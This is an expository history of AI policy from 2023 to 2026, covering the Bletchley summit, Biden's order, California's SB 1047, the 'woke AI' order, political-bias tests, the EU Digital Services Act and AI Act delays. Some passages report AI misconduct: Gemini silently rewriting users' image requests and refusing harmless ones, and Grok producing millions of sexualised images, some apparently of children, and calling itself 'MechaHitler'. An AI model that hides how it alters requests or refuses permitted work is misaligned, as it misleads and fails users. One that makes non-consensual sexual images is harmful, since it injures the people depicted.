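In March 2023 the British government published a plan to regulate AI through existing regulators, without a new law. Over the next three months Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, began planning a world summit on AI safety, and appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to run a £100 million taskforce. Hogarth had just published an essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". In October the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that researchers linked to effective altruism largely dominated Britain's work on regulating advanced AI.

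A week before the summit, a group of prominent scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called on governments to make companies legally liable for reasonably foreseeable and preventable harms from their most advanced models, according to BusinessLIVE's *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter* (2023). More than 100 trade unions and civil-society groups, by contrast, complained that Sunak had shut out the people AI already affected and was concentrating on remote dangers.

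On 1 November, at Bletchley Park, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It also mentioned bias and privacy, but created no duties for companies. In London the same day, US Vice-President Kamala Harris argued that if a faulty algorithm removes a man from his health plan, that is an existential threat to him.

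Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Several companies promised to let governments test new models before release, though no law required it. The institute was still a substantial gain for the extinction-risk camp because it gave a government its own staff who could check companies' claims about dangerous abilities. The scientists did not get their main legal demand, liability, and there was no new law for the workers and patients the unions had in mind.

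### Biden's order and the fellows in Washington

Biden signed his executive order on 30 October, two days before the summit. It combined the two camps' agendas. Under the Defense Production Act, companies training a model above 10^26 FLOP had to tell the government about the training, their security measures and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Other parts of the order directed federal agencies to prevent discrimination by software that screens tenants, job applicants and people claiming benefits. These parts continued the work of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and added deadlines for the agencies.

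The reporting duty gave officials information but no power to block a release. The order seems to have covered no finished model when Biden signed it, because nobody was known to have trained one above the reporting threshold. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

The order's origins caused more controversy than its contents. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, told an internal meeting in October that RAND's analyses had "informed" a key executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Politico later wrote that RAND staff had supplied substantial drafts, particularly for the section on reporting. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations. Open Philanthropy had given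 RAND $15.5 million that spring to study AI and biosecurity, and Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic.

Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the committee that oversees technology, demanded an explanation in a letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He noted that the order included all six recommendations a RAND researcher had made to Congress. That observation is useful, but other parts of the letter are unreliable. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of OpenAI and Anthropic, although its money comes from a Facebook founder. He also described the safety tests as "woke" and as a plan to control speech, which conflated two camps that had spent the year arguing with each other.

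Politico's October investigation found that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government. Three senators working on AI with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow who covered AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI. Congress has allowed non-profits to pay fellows' salaries since 1970.

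Critics made two complaints. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy employee sat on Anthropic's board. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji, from the present-harms camp, feared that the fellows would draw attention away from bias and privacy. Venkatasubramanian thought Congress had enough attention for only one AI law.

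Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not select applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. An August 2022 Open Philanthropy document weakens his claim about selection, because it said the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said nobody had to hold a particular worldview. On the conflict of interest, Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic into his philanthropy, and a spokesperson said the board member had no financial stake. Senator Martin Heinrich's office and the House Science Committee said their fellows worked under the direction of other staff, and Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had limited involvement in AI policy.

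Funders outside this camp also paid for government staff. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had indirectly paid the salaries of White House science staff. In December 2023, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Google and Microsoft were helping to pay for congressional AI fellows through a scientific association. These cases are a fair answer to anyone who singled out Open Philanthropy, but they make the general problem of outside funding worse.

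The critics also disagreed with the foundation about who would gain from licences. Raji expected only a few large companies to be able to afford them. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the rules would burden only those companies and so help smaller competitors, who would be exempt. Levine is right about start-ups that stay below the threshold, but Raji's point applies to any that want to grow past it, since they would have to meet the same costs with less money. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners". Congress passed no licensing law.

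### California's SB 1047

With Congress inactive, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It would have covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train, as well as expensive modifications of them. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor each year, report incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut down any copy they controlled. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) gives cyberattacks on infrastructure and the creation of weapons of mass destruction as the main examples. The state attorney general could have sued if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024).

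An early version of the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause such harm. This put the burden of proof on the developer, as the precautionary camp wants. In August Wiener changed the wording to "reasonable care", a standard from negligence law, which would let developers release a model without being sure it was safe, provided they had acted sensibly. He also dropped a planned state agency for the most advanced models.

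Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Anthropic asked for amendments and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investors Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The opponents agreed that the bill threatened innovation. OpenAI also argued that such rules should come from the federal government, although no federal rules were on the way.

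The present-harms camp had no common position on SB 1047. Encode Justice, a youth group that started in 2020 by opposing the use of risk scores like those of COMPAS in bail decisions, sponsored the bill. Its co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an extinction-risk group, and Economic Security California Action, a group concerned with economic power (Center for AI Safety Action Fund et al., *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Mozilla, which had wanted strict duties for general-purpose models in Europe, objected to the bill because it feared harm to developers who share their models openly. Many campaigners against discrimination worked instead on another Californian bill, AB 2930, which would have made companies test decision-making software for bias. Its author set it aside on the last night of the session.

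SB 1047 passed, with an Assembly vote of 41 to 9 according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave two main reasons. The first was that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous. The second was that the bill ignored whether a model was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

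The first of these reasons implies that the bill did too little and the second that it did too much, a contradiction Wiener complained about in a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The first reason looked stronger three months later, when DeepSeek released its cheap and capable model, but it would be a better argument for extending the law to more models than for having no law. The second overlooks that the bill's duties fell mainly on the developer of a model. A dentist who used a large model to book appointments would have had none. A supporter who blogs as thezvi summarised most of the duties as having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

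Newsom preferred to judge AI by its use, as the three European governments had argued for in 2023. The present-harms camp often starts from uses too, and he mentioned that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous month. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which is consistent with the weak form of precaution, and he appointed experts, including Li, to advise on new rules. California passed a milder law the following year.

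Newsom also began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were Californian. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes the industry's lobbying against the bill as intense. The lobbying probably influenced his decision, but it is unclear from the message how much.

### Expertise, money or timing

| Text | Force on companies | Main gain for the extinction-risk camp | Main gain for the present-harms camp | What happened next |
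|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's general-purpose rules | Binding, with fines | Risk tests for the largest models | Documentation for most models; discrimination counted among the risks | Duties began in August 2025 |
| Bletchley summit | None | A testing institute | A mention of bias and privacy | The institute continued under a new name |
| Biden's order | Reporting only | Safety-test results sent to government | Instructions to agencies on hiring, housing and benefits | Revoked in January 2025 |
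| SB 1047 | Binding | Safety plans and outside audits | Protection for whistleblowers | Vetoed |

Even so, a camp that had barely addressed the public before 2023 got its central idea into three government texts within six weeks. The explanation most flattering to the camp is its expertise. Zwetsloot said that government offices lacked specialists, and the camp could supply people with rare skills. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reported that Paul Christiano, who had helped invent a standard method of training chatbots, was on his way to a post at the American AI Safety Institute. But experts had also written the Blueprint, a 73-page document with no legal force.

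Donors paid for much of this expertise. Open Philanthropy gave $97 million to one think tank, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in 2019 and 2021. But the first $55 million arrived more than four years before the executive order, so funding alone cannot explain why governments acted when they did.

Timing explains that better. ChatGPT reached the public while the AI Act was still under negotiation and just before Sunak and Biden were looking for something to do about AI. The camp already had proposals and people who could explain them. By the summer of 2024 it had more supporters and more money, but the companies had organised against SB 1047, and almost two years had passed since the shock of ChatGPT. So timing seems to have given the camp its opportunity, while expertise, much of it paid for by donors, shaped the wording. The companies' resistance limited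 how strict any text was. None of the four texts required a licence, which even OpenAI's chief executive had recommended to the Senate in May 2023.

Lobbying records are a poor guide to any of this. Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, counted 451 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 a year earlier. Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million on lobbying, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of that concerned AI. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $80,000, according to a copy of the TIME article that Espiritdescali posted on a forum. That figure understates the extinction-risk camp's spending, because grants to think tanks and fellows' salaries do not count as lobbying. Much of what companies do does not count either. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch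 to educate Congress* describes lobbyists who brief lawmakers about the technology and who pointed to the lack of legislation as a sign of success.

European records have different gaps. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) reported that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with industry, and the group later put the full-year figure at 78%. Both figures show unequal access, but they leave out meetings in Paris and Berlin, where ministers decided to oppose the rules. LobbyControl, another campaign group, had to obtain Aleph Alpha's lobbying papers separately.

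Comparing a lobbyist's draft with the final law is more informative, but that method also has limits, as RAND's six recommendations show. Many people in Washington were already proposing to make developers report on their largest models, so the order might have contained such a rule even without RAND's draft.

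## "Woke AI", censorship claims and European speech rules, 2024–2026

While the extinction-risk camp was getting its ideas into legislation, the present-harms camp was losing influence in Washington over its long-standing request that developers correct biased output. In February 2024 Google made such a correction badly, which gave people who complain of language policing their best example.

### Gemini's historical images

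Google's Gemini chatbot gained a tool for making pictures of people at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing historical scenes that showed people of the wrong race. A press report on downes.ca describes a request for "a German soldier from 1943" that produced what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Right-wing accounts asked for the American Founding Fathers, reported getting mostly non-white figures, and in some cases presented the images as proof of a plot to avoid showing white people. Elon Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", according to Eastern Mirror (2024). Google had suspended the feature by 22 February (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

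Google had been trying to fix a real fault in image generators, which learn from existing pictures and often exaggerate the patterns in them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, gives the example of Stable Diffusion, another generator. About 80% of the inmates it drew had darker skin, although people of colour make up less than half of American prisoners.

According to Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager*, Gemini reworded each image request and passed it to a separate model, Imagen 2. The errors probably occurred because the rewording asked for a mix of people whatever the subject. Changing "a doctor" to "doctors of various ethnicities" is sensible, but the same addition to a request for a German soldier in 1943 produces a historically inaccurate picture. Rewording requests is easier than retraining the image model, but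 it is crude because it leaves that model unchanged.

Google's own explanation is less specific. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice-president at the company, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that staff had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for cases "that should clearly not show a range". He added that the model had become far more cautious than they intended and refused harmless requests. This caution could explain why some users couldn't get any pictures of white people.

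Critics treated the pictures as evidence that a company's politics decide what its products show. The episode is weak evidence against correcting bias in general, since brief testing with historical requests would have exposed the problem. But the critics had a good point about secrecy. Users could not see that Gemini was changing their requests, so they could not tell a clumsy instruction from a deliberate policy.

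### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, and told his audience that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025)). The order cites Gemini's pictures without naming the product. It also calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI", using an adjective more often heard from the extinction-risk camp.

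The order sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

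These principles bind agencies when they buy models. A company that sells nothing to the government has no duties under the order, which says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. A vendor that breaks the terms and does not fix the fault within a reasonable time can lose its contract and have to pay for the system's removal. But a vendor can meet the neutrality principle's openness requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question.

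In December, the budget director's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned this into purchasing rules. Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable-use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad answers, and a summary such as a model card. Vendors now submit these cards, which campaigners against bias invented, to show that their products are not "woke". Agencies may also ask for the results of political-bias tests, details of content filters, and any changes made to comply with rules other than US federal ones, including those of the EU and California. The rules exempt national-security systems and models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences, and they expire after two years unless the budget office extends them.

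Departments then wrote their own versions. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the rules on to its purchasing staff in an acquisition letter in May. In October the Pentagon gave contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, weakened its proposed AI contract terms. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* reported that the March draft would have required contractors to ensure that their systems did not intentionally encode partisan judgments. EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other groups objected in a joint letter. The final clause, mandatory from 19 October, calls only for "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and drops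 the list of principles. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, said "Hallelujah" in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that EFF's legal director said could mean very different things to different people.

### Does the order police speech?

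EFF called the order itself censorship. It accepts that the American constitution lets a government buy services that reflect its own views, but argues that federal contracts are lucrative enough to change what companies offer everyone else, and that developers would abandon efforts to reduce bias, making their models less accurate. The free-market think tank R Street thought the order was probably constitutional, but that letting officials define "ideological bias" set a dangerous precedent for an administration that says government should stay out of platforms' decisions about speech.

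Lawfare's *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order* makes the best case for the order's legality. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family-planning services on condition that the funded programme did not discuss abortion. In a later case, the court refused to let the government require charities fighting AIDS to adopt a policy against prostitution, because the requirement reached beyond the funded programme. Lawfare groups the order with *Rust* because the order specifies a product.

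The disagreement then depends on whether a company can sell the government one model and the public another. If it cannot, a rule for federal purchases applies to everybody in practice. According to Lawfare, separate versions are feasible because the order concerns judgments that developers build in deliberately, mostly late in training, and several versions can share the expensive earlier stages. This answers the legal objection well, but companies may also change their public products just to stay in the government's favour. ExecutiveGov reported in March 2026 that the administration had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude, in a dispute over limits on how the military could use it. The dispute was not about neutrality, but it showed vendors how quickly they can lose federal business.

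Another concern is that the order may not be enforced even-handedly. Lawfare pointed out that the order criticizes left-wing excesses but does not mention Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's xAI, even though Grok had recently called itself "MechaHitler".

### Measuring political slant

Researchers use several standards to test whether AI models are politically neutral. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to read answers from 24 models to 30 political questions and judge which way each answer leaned. On 18 of the questions, readers perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Democrats and Republicans saw this slant, but Republicans thought it was larger. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers became more hedged and readers found them less slanted.

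The same year, David Rozado avoided human judges in a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Among other tests, he compared the models' wording with phrases typical of Democratic and Republican members of Congress, and found it closer to the Democrats'. Paul Röttger and colleagues studied a more everyday use, help with writing, using IssueBench, their collection of about 2.5 million requests covering 212 political issues. Models from different companies leaned in similar ways, and on the issues where the team could compare them with American voters, they were closer to Democrats.

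Three quite different methods therefore found a slant in the same direction, but its size is much less certain. Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that models that pick one answer on a multiple-choice political test may give a different one when they can reply freely, so questionnaire results can partly reflect the format.

The companies' own tests make the problem look smaller. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use showed signs of political bias. Most people ask chatbots about other things, so that figure says little about the political conversations. Anthropic published a test the following month with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same task from opposite political sides. It scored a model as even-handed when both answers were equally helpful:

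| Model | Pairs handled evenly, by Anthropic's test |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

A Claude model did the grading, and Anthropic chose the questions. All these models now have successors. The method has an advantage over asking readers which way an answer leans, because nobody needs to know where the political centre is. But a model could help both sides equally and still be wrong about the facts, which the method would miss. Grok's high score shows that an average over ordinary requests may also miss a rare, spectacular failure.

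Readers' perceptions are a flawed measure of political slant, because an accurate answer about climate change can seem left-wing to someone who disputes the science. A developer who trained a model until nobody perceived a slant might have to make it less truthful, which would bring the order's two principles into conflict. A paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, quoted in FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’*, calls true political neutrality "theoretically and practically impossible". Lawfare accepts that but defends a weaker standard, under which a model should not volunteer firm opinions on contested questions without making clear that it is doing so. Developers could meet that standard, which would also have ruled out Gemini's hidden rewording.

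### How the Digital Services Act works

European governments had meanwhile regulated output by law, mainly through rules for the platforms that spread it. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the European Parliament passed by 539 votes to 54 in 2022, covers online intermediaries from small web hosts to social networks. It sets out what these companies must do about illegal speech but leaves the definition of illegal speech to other European and national laws.

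When someone reports a post as illegal, the platform must examine the report and decide promptly. If it removes the post, it must give the author its reasons, and the author can appeal within the company and then to an independent dispute body. These appeals address the complaint that people have no recourse when abuse filters wrongly flag their posts. No authority may require a platform to monitor everything its users write.

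The largest services have further duties. Peers (2026), a legal scholar, describes this special regime as the law's most prominent part. It applies to services with more than 45 million users in the EU, according to EUbusiness. Each year these companies must assess the risks their services create, including illegal content and harm to children, elections and fundamental rights such as free expression. They must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The Commission supervises them and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

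Outsiders can check some of this work. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) set out how approved researchers can obtain a platform's internal data to study these risks. The rules took effect on 29 October 2025, according to *Technical conditions and procedures under which providers of very large online platforms*, a notice from the Bulgarian communications regulator (CRC). They give researchers a legal route that AlgorithmWatch lacked when it abandoned its Instagram study in 2021.

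### The charge of censorship

The Commission issued its first DSA fine on 5 December 2025, fining Musk's platform X €120 million. According to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026), the Commission found that X had misled users by selling the blue tick that once marked a verified account, kept an inadequate public record of its advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted data. EDRi, in *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025), welcomed the decision as proof that the law could "bite". The White House and Vice-President JD Vance condemned it as an attack on free speech, according to El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026).

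The charge is wrong about that fine. None of the three breaches involved a failure to delete a post, and two concerned information X had withheld. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies, as Lecourrier.vn reported in *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

American critics have a better argument about the yearly risk assessments, which cover lawful as well as illegal content. A platform that leaves up too much risks a fine of 6% of its turnover, while one that deletes a lawful post usually risks only an appeal, so a cautious company will delete too much. In July 2025 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee published a report that made this case and argued that global companies would apply European standards to Americans. Its most striking evidence was a Commission workshop exercise that, by the committee's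 account, treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech.

Critics could also point to a public letter that Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of the DSA, sent Musk in August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Trump live on X. In it, Breton reminded Musk of his duties concerning harmful content. The Commission said that its president had approved neither the timing nor the wording. Breton left office the next month. His letter imposed no penalty, but it is hard to defend as neutral enforcement because it was timed to an interview with a presidential candidate.

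On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred Breton and four campaigners from the United States. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of organising efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing American viewpoints. The campaigners were:

- Imran Ahmed, the British head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which publishes research on abuse and falsehoods online;
- Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rates news sites for advertisers;
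- Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse.

Breton asked whether McCarthy's witch hunt was back and said that 90% of the European Parliament and all 27 governments had voted for the law. President Emmanuel Macron called the bans intimidation aimed at Europe's digital sovereignty. The Commission condemned them. The British government said more mildly that every country could set its own visa rules and that it supported the institutions that keep the most harmful content off the internet. Ahmed, a legal US resident with an American wife and child, sued, and within two days a federal judge temporarily barred the US government from detaining or deporting him.

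The campaigners had no power to remove posts. They had published research, lobbied, reported content and pressed advertisers, all of which is ordinary advocacy. A government has wide freedom to refuse visas, and the bans did not stop anyone from publishing, but punishing people for advocacy is hard to reconcile with a policy of defending free speech.

### Grok's sexualised images

Eight days after the visa announcement, users of X began asking Grok in large numbers to undress people in photographs. According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, this began after Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and X did not restrict the feature until 8 January. Citing the *New York Times* and CCDH, the article reports that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. CCDH, whose head the United States had just barred,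 estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images of all kinds, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

CCDH reached those figures by classifying a sample of 20,000 images and scaling up the results. The estimate for children therefore depends on about 100 pictures, and sampling error alone would put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. The problem was enormous even at the low end of that range. Whether each picture met the legal definition of child abuse material is a separate question.

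A Commission spokesman said of Grok's "spicy mode", "This is not spicy. This is illegal," according to NDTV Profit's *'No Place In Europe': EU Tightens Stance Against Musk's Grok AI*. On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that it is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before doing so. The reporting duty resembles what the precautionary camp wants because it applies before deployment, but it requires a company only to file the report, not to get permission.

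X appears to have done badly on both. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that the DSA covers it in both cases, though X might argue that it is a separate product. When she published on 3 December 2026, the Commission had not decided the case. The AI Act's ban on systems that make such images had just taken effect, and she questioned whether Europe needed another rule before it had enforced the existing ones.

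Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Ofcom could investigate X for what users shared there, but said it was not investigating xAI over the separate Grok app, because the Act did not cover every kind of chatbot. Britain's data-protection regulator started its own inquiry in February. French prosecutors added the images to an existing criminal inquiry into X and searched its Paris offices.

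American lawmakers and state officials acted against the same harm. On 13 January the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them. The next day California's attorney general, a Democrat, opened an investigation into xAI, and he later ordered the company to stop producing the images. Attorneys general from both parties also wrote to xAI. But the federal government remained a customer of the company, and in the same week Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks.

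### Which harms kept support from both parties

Both parties in Congress had already backed the Take It Down Act of May 2025. The law made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including images made with AI, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a request. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2. Trump signed it at a ceremony with his wife, Melania, who had campaigned for it.

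| Harm | Federal policy in the United States since 2025 | Law in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Already a crime; an inquiry into chatbots used by children | Already a crime; platforms must act on reports |
| Intimate images of adults without consent | Take It Down Act | DSA duties, and a ban in the AI Act on systems that make them |
| Biased automated decisions | Order to stop enforcing rules against unintended discrimination | AI Act duties for high-risk uses, now postponed |
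| Misinformation | Plan to delete the word from federal AI risk guidance | Largest platforms must assess risks to elections and public debate |

Rules against bias had lost the cross-party support they had in 2022, when a House committee backed the privacy bill. Trump described Biden's concern with equity as "toxic" ideology, according to Brookings, and in April 2025 he told agencies to give low priority to cases where a practice disadvantages a group but there is no proof of intent. The four-fifths rule and most audits of hiring software rest on the principle that such practices can be discriminatory. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, saying it might force models to produce false results. He also told officials to leave child-safety laws out of their proposal to override state rules.

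The surviving harms are easier to define. A sexual deepfake of a real woman or child has an identifiable victim, and hardly anyone defends the person who made it. Calling a statement misinformation requires an official to decide what is true, and calling a hiring tool biased requires someone to choose between competing definitions of fairness, as the argument over COMPAS showed. Many Republicans also believed that platforms had used such judgments mainly against them, while few people in either party thought a rule against sexual deepfakes would silence their own side.

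Despite agreement about the harm, EFF and other groups warned that the Take It Down Act could lead to the removal of lawful speech, because a platform with 48 hours to respond would delete posts first and check them later. Trump told Congress that he would use the Act himself, saying nobody was treated worse online than he was. Unlike the DSA, the Act gives people no right to appeal when a platform removes their post by mistake.

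## Europe delays and begins to enforce the AI Act, 2025–2026

While Washington was attacking Europe's rules for online speech, European governments were reconsidering their own AI law. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, which the present-harms camp had fought for over several years. A week later the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for the most capable models, which matter most to the extinction-risk camp.

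### The turn to investment

The change of mood became public in February 2025, when France hosted a successor to the Bletchley Park summit. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen set a target of €200 billion for the EU. Vice-President JD Vance told delegates that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and criticised European regulation. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration, even though it was not binding. In the same week the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive to help people harmed by AI sue for damages.

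In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the AI Act's high-risk duties, due in August 2026, and its duties for general-purpose models, due within weeks. Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* reports that 43 associations, including EDRi and the European consumer organisation BEUC, responded by asking the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause.

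Governments changed the Commission's mind about the high-risk duties. Sweden's prime minister asked for a pause in June, and in November France and Germany jointly asked for 12 more months. Their practical argument was that the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards. The maker of a CV-screening program, for example, would have had to show that its training data were representative without an agreed way to test this. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that the Commission should have supplied guidance, money and timely standards instead of changing the law.

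In the spring of 2025 the American government's mission in Brussels wrote to the Commission to oppose the planned code of practice for general-purpose models, which mostly concerned American companies. That November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel to looser digital rules, though he was mainly interested in the rules for platforms.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

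On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to amend several laws. Under the bill, duties for high-risk AI systems would start when the standards were ready, or on a fixed final date if they were not. Shortly before the proposal, in Amnesty International's *Joint statement*, 127 organisations had called the plan an attempt to dismantle protections "covertly". MLex's *EU 'digital omnibus' plan risks gutting GDPR and AI Act* reports a similar warning from BEUC.

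In April 2026, 41 organisations asked Parliament and the Council to reject the whole bill. In their letter, published by EDRi (2026), they complained that the Commission had presented large changes as technical ones and had produced no impact assessment. They also objected that all three institutions wanted to make it harder for equality and human-rights bodies to get documents directly from companies and public authorities. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the institutions failed to reach a deal on 29 April but reached one on 7 May after nine hours of talks. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July.

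| Subject | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | Duties start when standards are ready, by December 2027 at the latest | Duties start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | The same, by August 2028 at the latest | Duties start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 |
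| Public registration of systems that their makers consider exempt | Abolished | Kept, with less information |
| AI in machinery | Stays under the AI Act | Moves largely to machinery law |
| Systems that make intimate images without consent | No ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Main duties for general-purpose models | No delay | No delay |

The companies asked for a two-year delay and got 16 months for the listed uses, 12 months for products and none for general-purpose models. But the postponement has a lasting effect because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin, unless the maker significantly changes the design later. An employer could buy a hiring program in 2027 and use it for years without the maker ever following the procedure.

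The campaigners' clearest success was preserving a registration requirement. A company whose product falls within a high-risk area may decide that the product is not high-risk, for example because it only tidies the layout of CVs. The Commission wanted to stop requiring such companies to register. In EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026), 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals argued that this would weaken enforcement and save companies very little. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement, but under their versions of the bill the public database would not include the company's reason for exempting itself, which would make a false claim harder to spot.

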